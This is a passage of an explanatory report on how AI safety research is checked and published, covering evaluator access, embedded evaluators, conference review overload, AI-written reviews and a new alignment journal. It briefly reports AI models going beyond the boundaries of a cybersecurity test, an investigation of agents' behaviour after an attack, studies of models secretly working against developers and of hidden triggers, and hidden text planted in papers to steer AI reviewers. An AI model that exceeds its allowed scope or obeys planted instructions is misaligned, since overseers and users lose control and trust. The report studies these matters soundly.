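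Such examples show that companies sometimes disclose awkward findings, but not how much they keep hidden. Company research deserves the most trust when outsiders can repeat it, or when the company would suffer from getting the answer wrong. It deserves less trust when the company reports that its product does not cause a harm that people could sue over.

### Publishing rules, contracts and legal risk

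Strauss and colleagues saw signs of a general fall in published AI research between 2023 and 2024, which was especially steep at Google DeepMind. They cite a report by the journalists Heikkilä and Morris that DeepMind might be holding work back for competitive reasons. DeepMind may also have published less because it had taken on Google's Gemini models and its researchers had a product to build. Trade secrets and safety findings are hard to separate, since a paper explaining why a model misbehaves may also explain how to train one.

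Outsiders who want to see unreleased models have to accept confidentiality terms. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that the agreements for METR's early tests of GPT-4 and Claude gave it no right to share its findings with anyone else. METR asked people not to call these tests audits. In *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Reuters reports seeing a more recent contract that can stop evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Strauss and colleagues note that academic partnerships also often require company approval for publication.

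Researchers without a contract are freer to publish but take a legal risk. A tester who tries to make a public chatbot produce dangerous instructions may be breaking its terms of service. The company could sue the tester or close their account, which would end the study. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to promise not to sue or close the accounts of people who test in good faith and report flaws responsibly. Most testers will never face a lawsuit, but a cautious university lawyer may stop a project because one is possible.

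Strauss and colleagues propose legal protection for companies too. Companies would share limited samples of their usage records with verified academics and more with accredited auditors under confidentiality agreements, while regulators could demand records. The proposal is modelled on banking, where American law requires banks to report suspicious transactions and protects them from being sued for an honest report. Companies have more reason to share evidence of harm if sharing it doesn't increase their liability. But a broad protection could also take away a victim's best evidence in court.

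Protection for testers also needs limits. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which its models went beyond the intended boundaries of a cybersecurity test (OpenAI, 2026). A promise by OpenAI not to sue a tester would not bind a third party whose computers the model had entered.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Later that month the heads of several AI companies signed a White House accord that included independent review but no details of how the reviews should work.

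The Hugging Face investigation had already shown why the terms of access matter. OpenAI first offered METR and Redwood two days on its premises. They eventually got six days over three visits, but received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. Readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* also noted that the investigators had seven set questions and one week of activity to examine, and couldn't query the model responsible for most of that activity. OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't query it either, because the company had locked the model away after the attack.

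The investigators had too much material to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One commenter estimated the computing cost at about $400,000, which OpenAI paid. The agents mostly ran on a model that had a small part in the attack, and their summaries sometimes understated what the attackers had done.

OpenAI also removed confidential information from the report. METR and Redwood said they changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. They also admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident had affected how they wrote and redacted the report. This is good evidence that a company can influence a report without vetoing anything. METR takes no payment for such work, according to its *Featured Research*, and raised about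 $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026. Its weakness is that it depends on companies for access, which donors can't provide.

The same problem arose in negotiations over the embedded evaluators. Reuters' sources said that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before would control their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information and did not seek approval over whole reports.

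The resulting agreements differ considerably. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes Anthropic's. OpenAI announced its four agreements in November, and Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes their terms at length.

| Evaluator | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
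| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Can speak freely only with approved staff |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results on internal models |
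| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closest to the pledge. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction. These details come from Anthropic, so METR's published reports will be a better test of them.

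OpenAI's agreements fall well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told NPR in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI must also approve each member of the assessor's team. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may at least say when OpenAI has refused. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

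Employees may also be afraid to talk to outside evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but colleagues who believe the two may avoid evaluators even if the contract lets them talk.

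Evaluators' financial ties to the companies they assess are another concern. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consultancy that Anthropic will pay for the work and already runs a joint business group with. An open letter from evaluators, since signed by more than 200 researchers, says that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Accenture may do excellent work, but an unfavourable report could cost it much more than the evaluation fee.

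Even employee-level access wouldn't be enough to establish whether a model is safe. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood says it is very difficult to make sure that results are informative about situations outside the test. Anthropic's own staff face the same difficulty, even with full access to the company's models.

### Signs that someone independent checked a finding

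METR's staff have contributed to a standard called AEF-1 on the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations, according to METR (2025). Few readers will look up a standard, but they can look for these signs in a report:

- The checkers ran tests of their own. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes this from confirming that a company carried out its own assessment properly. A confirmation can easily miss a danger the company never looked for.
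- They used the model that the claim is about, with enough time and computing power to be surprised by it. A test of the public version may reveal little about a more capable internal one.
- They chose the questions, or they say who did.
- The company could remove secrets but not conclusions, and the checkers say whether anything important is missing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, includes such a statement.
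- They list what they couldn't examine. A report on unreleased models that mentions no limits is more likely to be incomplete than perfect.
- They disclose money, free computing time and other business with the company.
- They have disagreed with a company in print and still get access. METR found Anthropic's redactions justified on balance in 2025 and its reasoning inadequate in May 2026, and by October it had six people inside the company.
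- Someone who needed no permission has repeated the result, usually on a model with downloadable weights.

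## How conferences choose papers and what overload does to safety work

For many safety papers, the only formal independent check is conference review, in which a few researchers each spend a few hours on the paper. Submissions have grown so quickly that organisers struggle to find enough qualified reviewers to do even this. They have responded with limits on authors, traps for careless reviewers and trials of AI reviews.

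### One review cycle

ICLR 2026 received 19,525 valid submissions, according to ICLR's retrospective on the process. The organisers desk-rejected 779 of them for breaking rules on procedure or content. The 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, about four each. Authors could read the reviews and reply. They withdrew 5,042 papers, about a quarter of the total, many presumably after bad reviews. The chairs accepted 5,355 papers and rejected 8,408.

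ICLR accepted 5,355 of its 19,525 submissions and reports an acceptance rate of 27.4 per cent. It accepted 39 per cent of the papers that reached a decision. The lower figure is more useful to someone deciding whether to submit, because it counts withdrawn and desk-rejected papers as submissions. The published numbers contain a small overlap or error, since desk rejections, withdrawals and decisions add up to 59 more than the total number of submissions.

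*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports 75,800 reviews of 19,490 papers, or just under four per paper. Dividing the reviews by only the decided papers would give 5.5 each, which is too high because many of the withdrawn papers had reviews too.

The 2026 cycle was also disrupted midway, when someone exploited a flaw in OpenReview, the website that runs the review process, and released the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs for a large share of the papers. ICLR soon received reports of collusion, threats and harassment, and some reviewers felt pressured to change their scores. ICLR reset all scores to what they had been before the authors replied, froze the discussion and gave every paper a new area chair, who had to judge how the discussion would probably have ended. It found that the relation between scores and acceptances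 was similar to that in earlier years and concluded that its response had worked. But the overall pattern could look normal even if the new chairs misjudged many individual papers.

### Growth and the reviewing load

| Conference | Earlier submissions | Latest submissions |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 9,467 (2020), 21,575 (2025) | 30,709 or about 40,000 (2026) |
| AAAI | about 15,000 (2025) | more than 30,000 (2026) |
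| ICML | | 26,600 (2026) |
| ICLR | 19,525 (2026) | about 60,000 (2027, unofficial) |

The NeurIPS figures up to 2025 come from NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs*. For 2026, *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) gives 30,709, while *Three Machine Learning Publication Venues for the Research Agent Era* (Raffel) gives about 40,000. Estimates for ICML 2026 range from over 24,000 to over 33,000. The table uses the count of 26,600 valid submissions from *Rejoinder* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two of whose authors helped to organise the conference. Counts can differ because some include papers that authors never finished or later withdrew.

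The figure of 60,000 submissions for ICLR 2027 is plausible, but it isn't an official count and may include papers that ICLR will remove as invalid. Hiemstra (2026) gave it in a social media post on 8 October, about two weeks after the deadline in ICLR's call for papers. He attached a screenshot of another post, which claimed that ICLR 2027 had received more submissions than all previous years combined. The description of the screenshot gives 55,972 for 2026, nearly three times the official number. That is probably the running total since 2013, which would make the screenshot's claim consistent with the 60,000 figure. Arbuzov and colleagues, citing *Nature*, also write that submissions look set to exceed 60,000.

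At four reviews per paper, 60,000 papers need 240,000 reviews, so the 2026 reviewers would have to write about 13 each instead of four. Arbuzov and colleagues assume a proper review takes two hours, so each reviewer's work would rise from about eight hours to 27. To keep the load at its 2026 level, ICLR would need some 57,000 reviewers.

Conferences can find more reviewers only by lowering their standards. AAAI, a large general AI conference, recruited over 28,000 committee members for 2026, nearly three times as many as the year before. NeurIPS 2025 had 1,663 area chairs, or one for every 13 papers, and 199 senior area chairs, or one for every 108. More of the area chairs than usual had nominated themselves, so more were new to the job. NeurIPS also reported that some reviewers raised their scores just to end an argument with the authors, then stayed silent or critical in private.

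### How much depends on chance

In 2021 NeurIPS had two committees independently review about 10 per cent of its submissions. The committees disagreed about 23 per cent of these papers, according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023), which also estimates that about half of the accepted papers would change if NeurIPS ran the process again.

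The two results describe the same thing. Suppose each committee accepts 23 papers out of 100. If they disagree about 23 papers, each committee has accepted 11 or 12 that the other rejected, which is about half of its list. Two committees choosing 23 papers at random would disagree about 35 and have only about five in common. So reviewers do much better than a lottery, and the committees agree on rejecting about 65 papers, but a paper that one committee accepts has only about an even chance of being accepted by the other.

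The committees agreed even less about the best papers. Each picked 25 to 29 for special presentation, and only three were on both lists.

It is possible to estimate how noisy a single review is. Suppose the true quality of papers varies with a variance of 1, and each review adds random error with a variance of v. If two panels of k reviewers score the same papers, the correlation between their average scores is

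r = 1 / (1 + v/k)

NeurIPS ran a similar experiment in 2014 and found a correlation of 0.55. With three reviewers, that gives v = 2.45, so the error in one review varies more than twice as much as the quality it is meant to measure. Eight reviewers would raise the correlation to 0.77. In a simulation by Arbuzov and colleagues, a paper that belongs in the top 3 to 10 per cent had a 74 per cent chance of acceptance with three reviews and a 90 per cent chance with eight. But at ICLR's reported size, each extra review per paper would take 120,000 hours.

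The committees in 2014 disagreed about 25.9 per cent of papers, so seven years of growth hadn't made the process noticeably more arbitrary. *The Review Lottery* (2026) used ICLR's reviews from 2017 to 2025 to simulate two committees with three reviewers each, and found about as much disagreement as at NeurIPS in 2021. This suggests the noise isn't peculiar to NeurIPS. However, submissions to NeurIPS have more than tripled since 2021, and reviewers now have AI systems that can write their reviews.

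These experiments measure whether reviewers agree, not whether they are right. Two committees may both accept a fashionable paper with a serious mistake. Beygelzimer and colleagues also found that accepting a smaller share of papers would probably make the process more arbitrary, so a conference can't solve the problem by becoming stricter. They advise authors not to be too discouraged by a rejection.

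### AI-written reviews and invented references

About 21 per cent of ICLR 2026 reviews were fully AI-written, according to detection labels that Baumann and colleagues used. Detectors make mistakes, and ICLR allowed reviewers to use AI if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. ICLR therefore ran two detectors, told area chairs which reviews both had flagged, and left them to judge the quality of those reviews. ICLR had warned reviewers that very poor reviews could lead it to reject their own papers.

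Many papers cited publications that don't exist, a common error when an AI system writes a reference list. ICLR's software compared references with several databases, but it also flagged genuine ones, such as foreign papers cited under translated titles. ICLR therefore rejected a flagged paper only after at least three people had checked it. The checks were worthwhile because an invented reference is a clear sign that nobody read the text carefully. But invented references are among the easiest errors to find, and checking them against a database doesn't reveal whether an experiment was badly designed.

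For its 2026 conference, ICML had one group of reviewers who had agreed not to use AI and another who could use it for limited help. To catch reviewers who broke the no-AI rule, the organisers hid text in the papers instructing any AI system that read them to include certain phrases in its review. They checked about 800 suspicious reviews by hand and rejected 497 papers, about 2 per cent of submissions, because an author had broken the rule as a reviewer. The rejections concerned only reviewers who had agreed not to use AI, although Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use* describes it as banned for all ICML reviewers.

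The strongest argument for the test is that conferences have little reason to trust reviewers who can break an explicit promise without consequences. But rejecting all of a reviewer's papers also punishes co-authors who did nothing wrong. *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*, a blog post that calls the whole process absurd, predicts that reviewers will check for hidden text next time. It argues that people hand reviews to AI because conferences give them a burdensome and largely meaningless task.

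A separate ICML experiment suggests the test missed most offenders. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that 22.5 per cent of reviewers under the no-AI rule admitted in an anonymous survey that they had used AI anyway. Of those allowed limited help, 36.5 per cent admitted at least one forbidden use. Only 1,486 of more than 17,000 reviewers answered, so the true rates may differ, but ICML flagged only about 1 per cent of all reviews. A reviewer who copied a few paragraphs into a chatbot could easily have avoided detection.

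In the experiment, ICML randomly assigned some reviewers and papers to one of the two rules. The rule had almost no effect on scores, final decisions or reviewers' confidence, though reviews under the looser rule were 5.5 to 7 per cent longer. This is good evidence that switching from one rule to the other changes little. It doesn't show that AI-written reviews are harmless, because many people in both groups used AI in ways their rule prohibited.

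### Should AI write official reviews?

AAAI went further and produced AI reviews itself. For its 2026 conference, all 22,977 papers that entered full review got a clearly labelled AI review in addition to at least two human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that examined each paper's story, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance in turn, with tools to run code and search the web. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. It gave no score and replaced no human reviewer. Producing all the reviews took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper, which OpenAI covered by donating credits.

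In 5,834 survey responses, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria. On a scale from −2 to 2, the AI reviews scored 0.67 higher for finding technical errors. But respondents also thought the AI reviews were more likely to exaggerate minor problems and to contain technical errors of their own. Among the committee members, 47 per cent agreed that the AI review had found something a human would have had trouble catching, and 49 per cent that it had missed something a human would probably have caught. Only 14 per cent said it had changed their view of the paper.

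These results support using AI as an extra reader, especially for checking equations and code. They don't show that AAAI chose better papers, because every paper got an AI review, leaving no comparison group. People who liked the reviews may also have been more willing to answer the survey.

Baumann and colleagues argue that AI systems should not produce reviews yet. They generated new reviews for 60 ICLR papers and found that AI reviewers were much more alike than human ones, often asking the same generic questions about different papers. Averaging several reviews only reduces errors that differ between reviewers, so if four copies of a model all miss the same flaw, using four is no better than using one. They also had a language model rewrite papers after seeing the AI reviews, in a way meant to leave the science unchanged. The AI reviewers then gave scores 0.45 points higher on average.

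Baumann and colleagues also found, less convincingly, that human scores predicted acceptance better than the scores in AI-written reviews across about 8,000 ICLR papers. Area chairs saw the scores before deciding and may have trusted the human ones more, so this doesn't show which scores were more accurate. The study also tested GPT-5.1 and a Claude model that newer systems have since overtaken. Even with a better model, though, authors might tailor their papers to the AI reviewer as long as they can test drafts on the same model.

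AI can also help authors before they submit. In September 2026 ICLR (2026) offered authors free feedback from Google's Paper Assistant Tool, and reviewers could not see this feedback. At ICML, 35 per cent of responding authors with theoretical results had reported that the tool found significant gaps that took over an hour to fix. This figure is self-reported, and the conference published it together with Google. But the tool seems a low-risk way to correct mistakes, because authors can ignore bad advice and no paper's acceptance depends on it, though it won't reduce the number of papers that need reviewers.

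### Limits on authors and other reforms

ICLR's 2027 rules limit each person to 20 submissions. They also limit each person to one submission with no author qualified to review, where being qualified means having published at one of a list of major conferences and journals. If someone exceeds either limit, ICLR chooses at random which of their excess papers to reject. Every paper with a qualified author must have an author who reviews at least three papers, and anyone with three or more submissions must review at least six.

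These duties help but don't cover the load. If a fifth of 60,000 papers have no qualified author and the other 48,000 each supply one person who writes three reviews, those people write 144,000 of the 240,000 reviews needed. Prolific authors owe more than three reviews, but the number stops rising after their third paper. Someone with 20 papers owes six reviews, while those papers need about 80. Co-authors will write some of the rest, but the same person can be the qualified reviewer for many papers.

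ICLR justifies the limits by arguing that expert attention is scarce and AI has made it easy to produce something that looks like a paper. About 20 per cent of its 2026 submissions had no author on the reviewing committee. ICLR says it desk-rejected a quarter of these. That would be nearly 1,000 papers, but its retrospective gives 779, so the two posts must count differently. Those that went to full review were accepted about half as often as papers with an author on the committee. The cap of 20 directly affects few people, since fewer than 0.2 per cent of authors exceeded it in 2026 and nobody had more than 20 papers accepted. Its main purpose is to stop mass submission and to stop people evading the newcomer rule by adding a qualified co-author to every paper.

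The organisers admit that the rules will hurt some good researchers, including people who have published in other fields and juniors with several unpublished papers. The rules also give newcomers a reason to offer authorship to someone who did none of the work. Cao, Li and colleagues point out that when papers have more than three authors, a conference can't enforce a limit without sometimes harming innocent co-authors. If a professor has 25 submissions and ICLR removes five at random, one of the five may be a student's only paper.

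In the simulation by Arbuzov and colleagues, the newcomer rule blocked 3.6 per cent of papers and saved about 4 per cent of reviewing hours. Newly arrived authors led 76 per cent of the blocked papers, though they made up only 29 per cent of authors. The rule did not improve the quality of accepted papers. But Arbuzov and colleagues assumed that newcomers are as able as everyone else, and ICLR's acceptance figures suggest that newcomers' papers are weaker on average, so the simulation may underestimate what the rule achieves.

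A cap on submissions per author may not slow the growth. The preprint server arXiv limited authors to two papers a month from October 2026, after a record 40,363 submissions in September. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports 42,000 in October. One likely reason is that, according to The Insider, the limit applies only to the person who uploads a paper, so co-authors can take turns.

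Arbuzov and colleagues would rather change how conferences review papers. In their plan, an AI system first screens out papers with basic flaws. People who submitted other papers then rank short summaries of the rest, ten at a time, and only about the top 30 per cent get full reviews. Arbuzov and colleagues calculate that this would take 3.4 hours per submission instead of six and select better papers. Their calculation assumes that people can judge a summary about as reliably as reviewers judge a whole paper, which nobody has measured. Papers with exciting claims but weak evidence might do well in the summary ranking, and most authors would get no written human review.

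Conferences could also ask authors to rank their own papers by quality. Suppose reviewers give an author's papers A and B scores of 5 and 6, but the author ranks A higher. Su and colleagues' method would change both scores to 5.5, the smallest adjustment that respects the ranking. In data from ICML 2023, a version of this method reduced the average squared error in scores by about 21 per cent. But those authors knew their rankings would have no consequences. If rankings did have consequences, an author might rank a borderline paper above one that is sure to get in. Su and colleagues therefore suggest using the adjusted scores mainly to show area chairs which papers need a closer look. In 2026, ICML began testing rankings that do have consequences.

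### What overload does to safety research

Most of this evidence concerns AI papers in general. The most direct evidence about safety papers is their rising share of accepted papers, which counts against the simple view that overloaded conferences shut safety research out. But the conference count leaves out rejected papers, so it can't be used to tell whether safety papers are accepted at the same rate as others. If safety papers made up 12 per cent of submissions and 8 per cent of acceptances, their acceptance rate would be two-thirds of the average, even if more were accepted each year. ICLR makes rejected papers public, so someone could sort them by subject and compare the rates.

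The effects of overload on delay, matching, topics and errors are therefore inferences from how the system works. Delay is the easiest to calculate. The main machine-learning conferences have deadlines about four months apart. If a paper has the same chance p of acceptance each time, and its authors keep trying, the expected delay from rejections is

4 × (1 − p) / p months

| | p = 25% | p = 50% |
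|---|---|---|
| Expected number of rejections | 3 | 1 |
| Expected delay | 12 months | 4 months |
| Chance of acceptance within three attempts | 58% | 88% |
| Chance of six rejections in a row | 18% | 2% |

The average acceptance rate at NeurIPS is about 25 per cent. In the simulation by Arbuzov and colleagues, a paper that belongs between the top 10 and 25 per cent has a 51 per cent chance of acceptance, so even a paper that deserves acceptance can expect to lose four months. The formula doesn't account for authors improving their papers between attempts, or for weak papers probably failing again. In *Position*, Chen, Duan and colleagues (2025) argue that AI results often go out of date in under seven months, so a rejected paper may no longer seem new when its authors resubmit it. They didn't systematically measure how quickly results go out of date, but if they are right, the delay is worse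 than the formula suggests.

Conference delays hurt people who need an accepted paper to get a job, a visa or a place on a doctoral programme. ICLR's original timetable for 2027 allowed 12 weeks from deadline to decision, which is as long as a MATS fellowship. A fellow who submits a paper in the last week will spend three months looking for work before hearing back, or seven if the first conference rejects the paper and the second accepts it. Delays don't necessarily stop people from using a result, since Anthropic adopted inoculation prompting before ICLR had published anything about it.

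Poor matching of reviewers probably affects some safety subjects more than others. NeurIPS says its existing reviewers may not be qualified to judge new topics such as language models. It has also relied more on automatic matching and less on reviewers' own choices of papers, because some people were using those choices to get friends' papers. Interpretability has enough authors to review each other's papers, but AI control has only nine papers in the conference count. Even if each had six different authors, that would be only 54 people, some with conflicts of interest. Most control papers will therefore go to reviewers who must learn the subject as they read.

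The list of venues that qualify someone to review for ICLR makes this slightly worse. It covers the large machine-learning, language, vision and robotics conferences, but not FAccT or *Nature*, so safety researchers who have published mainly on forums and ethics researchers who have published only at FAccT count as newcomers. They can submit only one paper unless a qualified co-author joins them, and they don't count towards the reviewers ICLR requires. ICLR invites suggestions for the list.

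A reviewer with little time can check a better score on a known benchmark more quickly than an argument about systems that don't exist yet. Chen and colleagues think competition already leads AI researchers to chase such scores, and they calculate that output per academic in AI has doubled in a decade to more than 4.5 papers a year. If that pressure applies to safety, it favours work with numerical measures of success, such as resistance to jailbreaks, over theory and new threat models. The conference count is consistent with this, with far more papers on adversarial robustness and red-teaming than on control. But this difference could equally reflect what people prefer to study or what companies pay for.

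A flood of weak papers may also make reviewers suspicious of whole subjects. ICLR's organisers refer to a complaint by another conference's chairs about "theoryslop" and "slopterpretability", meaning shallow AI-assisted work in theory and interpretability. Both subjects are important to safety, and a reviewer who has just read several such papers may not judge the next one fairly.

Errors that reviewers miss are the most serious concern, because other researchers build on accepted results. ICLR doesn't require reviewers to read appendices or examine code, and a careful check can take far longer than a review. No reviewer with two hours could have found the hidden triggers in inoculation prompting, for example. If 5 per cent of accepted papers had a serious flaw, a project that relied on ten of them would have about a 40 per cent chance of relying on at least one flawed result. It therefore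 makes sense for a safety team to rerun the experiments its project most depends on, even when a leading conference has accepted the papers.

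## Journals, preprints and forums as other ways to publish

Researchers who don't want to depend on a conference can put a preprint online, post on a forum, present at a workshop or submit to a journal. Company researchers can also publish reports through their employer. Many use several of these routes for the same work, as both inoculation prompting groups did.

### Speed, checking and reputation

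| Route | Typical time to publication | Who checks the work | Value for an academic career | Use to policymakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint | Days | Moderators, briefly | Some, if people cite it | Early, but they must judge it themselves |
| Company report | Whenever the company chooses | Staff, sometimes outsiders | Little at most universities | Often the only evidence on unreleased models |
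| Alignment Forum | Hours | Anyone who chooses to comment | Very little | Low, unless an adviser reads the forum |
| Workshop | Weeks or months | Reviewers, usually quickly | Little | Low |
| Conference | Three months or more | Three or four reviewers | High in computer science | Fairly high |
| Traditional journal | Often many months | A few experts, over several rounds | High in most subjects | High |

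These are rough judgements about typical cases. Some come from the founders of the Alignment Journal, a new peer-reviewed journal, who found serious faults with every existing route. They consider traditional journals slow, expensive and unfamiliar with alignment, and conference reviewers rushed and poorly motivated. The founders have an interest in criticising the other routes, but most of their complaints are common.

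Authors can get feedback much faster from forums than from conferences. For its 2026 conference, AAAI set a separate timetable for alignment papers, with full papers due on 1 August 2025 and final decisions on 8 November, 14 weeks later. An author who posts on the Alignment Forum can get useful criticism the same day.

Forum readers choose what to read, so a popular post may get closer scrutiny than any conference paper, while a long proof that only five people could check may get none. Journals and conferences at least make someone read such a proof. Workshops do too, but their reviewers are also under strain. Submissions to the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop more than doubled between its 2025 and 2026 editions, which were seven months apart. Its chairs, though experts in the subject, often read an abstract three times without understanding its claims.

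Officials who can't judge a technical argument need someone to vouch for it, so peer review gives a paper credibility with them as well as with researchers. This may be one reason journals still matter in subjects close to regulation. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) reviewed 112 studies on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Forty were journal articles, 35 were preprints and 31 were conference papers. However, an official who has to decide about a new model this month can't wait for journal publication and may have to rely on the developer's own report.

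### Why conferences publish so little on some subjects

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, the source of the conference count, classifies only nine of its 2,328 safety papers as work on control, five as work on model organisms (deliberately faulty models), three as work on biological risk and two as work on AI welfare. Either authors rarely submit papers on these topics or reviewers rarely accept them.

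If reviewers accepted 25 per cent of submissions, five accepted papers would mean about 20 submissions in eight years. If there were 100 submissions, reviewers would have accepted only 5 per cent, and it would be fair to suspect them of disliking the subject. Counting the papers on the subject that ICLR rejected could show which figure is closer.

Authors' choices are probably the main reason for the low counts for model organisms and control. Both subjects are experimental, so ordinary machine-learning reviewers should find them easier to judge than agent foundations, the mathematical study of how goal-directed systems reason and act. Yet agent foundations has 27 papers in the count. Much of the work on control comes from companies and nonprofits, whose staff need conference papers less for their careers. Control is also a newer subject, and some papers that build deliberately faulty models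 were probably counted under other headings.

Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, counted 2,182 safety papers at ten conferences from 2020 to 2025. The share on agent foundations, which is theoretical work, fell from 17.6 to 0.6 per cent. Those shares work out at about six papers in 2020 and seven or eight in 2025, so conferences published about as much of this theory as before while the rest of safety research grew more than 30-fold. Either few people write such papers or they publish them elsewhere. The Alignment Journal's founders believe much of this work stays on forums and in private discussions because it lacks a good venue.

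### The Alignment Journal

The journal grew out of ILIAD, a conference on the mathematics of alignment. According to *Proceedings of ILIAD*, the organisers took more than eight months to publish nine papers from the first conference in 2024. They had assigned reviewers at random from the authors, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. For the 2025 conference, ODYSSEY, they tried paying reviewers and publishing the reviewers' summaries. They announced the journal in 2026.

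The Alignment Journal is for work on the scientific foundations of understanding and steering AI systems. Its editors want claims whose significance "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark", such as theorems or precise conceptual arguments. They welcome negative results, including refutations of published papers. They will reject benchmarks, most surveys, and interpretability papers that only report what someone found in a model. For now, they are also unlikely to review work on ethics, governance or security engineering.

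So the journal would fill only some of the gaps that conferences leave. A control paper that proves a guarantee would fit well, and so might a rigorous study of misalignment in a leading model, but a paper on biological risk probably wouldn't. The editors might also have rejected the original inoculation prompting papers, because they don't accept training methods that lack a principled basis and are justified mainly by performance. The later discovery of hidden triggers would have had a better chance of acceptance.

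Eight senior editors make the scholarly decisions. They include Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical guarantees for safe agents, and Benjamin Van Roy of Stanford and Google DeepMind. The senior editors usually recruit another editor to handle each paper. The managing editors, Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, run operations. Another seven people, including Paul Christiano, who originated RLHF, and Geoffrey Irving of Resolution, advise but do not handle papers. In early September 2026, the editors were inviting selected authors to submit and planned to open submissions to everyone in October.

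### How the editors plan to review papers

Each accepted paper will have its usual abstract and another by a reviewer, who explains what the paper adds, what it assumes and who should read it. ODYSSEY's examples are more candid than most abstracts. Daniel Herrmann, reviewing a decision theory paper by Abram Demski, praised its conceptual contribution but warned that its theorems rely on strong assumptions and that some readers may find the proofs anticlimactic. Authors don't have to agree with the reviewer's abstract, but they can withdraw the paper if they can't get it changed. The option to withdraw could lead reviewers to soften their criticism, though the organisers saw very little conflict at ODYSSEY.

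Under the Alignment Journal's draft rules, reviewers know who wrote the paper but stay anonymous to the authors during the review, and their discussion is private. If the editors accept the paper, they normally publish the reviewers' names. If they reject it, the reviewers stay anonymous, but the authors can make the discussion public. This anonymity makes it safer for junior researchers to criticise senior ones, but a reviewer could also unfairly get a good paper rejected without being identified.

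The editors will list papers under review on the journal's homepage so that anyone can volunteer to review one. They also use language models to suggest reviewers, which makes sense for a journal that needs experts from several fields. A bad suggestion wastes only a few moments of an editor's time.

Authors and reviewers at the Alignment Journal may use AI freely but remain responsible for what they submit. The journal may also provide a report from a specialised AI service, which costs about $30 per paper. Reviewers would submit their own reports first so that the AI report doesn't influence them. The journal's founders are interested in copying an ICLR trial from 2025, in which an AI system privately commented on more than 20,000 reviews. Twenty-seven per cent of the reviewers who received comments revised their reviews, and in blind comparisons people preferred the revised version 89 per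 cent of the time. The trial shows that AI can improve how a review reads, but it doesn't show that ICLR accepted better papers.

### Paying the reviewers

The founders' draft payment scheme can be written as

payment = q × ($100 + $20 × pages) + $100 × weeks early + $300 if the reviewer writes the abstract

where q is 1 for a standard review and 2 for an excellent one, and the normal deadline is four weeks. A standard review of a 20-page paper within three weeks earns $500 + $100 = $600. An excellent one within two weeks by the reviewer who also writes the abstract earns $1,000 + $200 + $300 = $1,500.

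Having three people review a 20-page paper would cost $2,100 if they all did standard work within three weeks and $3,900 if they all did excellent work within two, including one reviewer's abstract. The founders consider an average of $3,000 reasonable because they estimate that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce.

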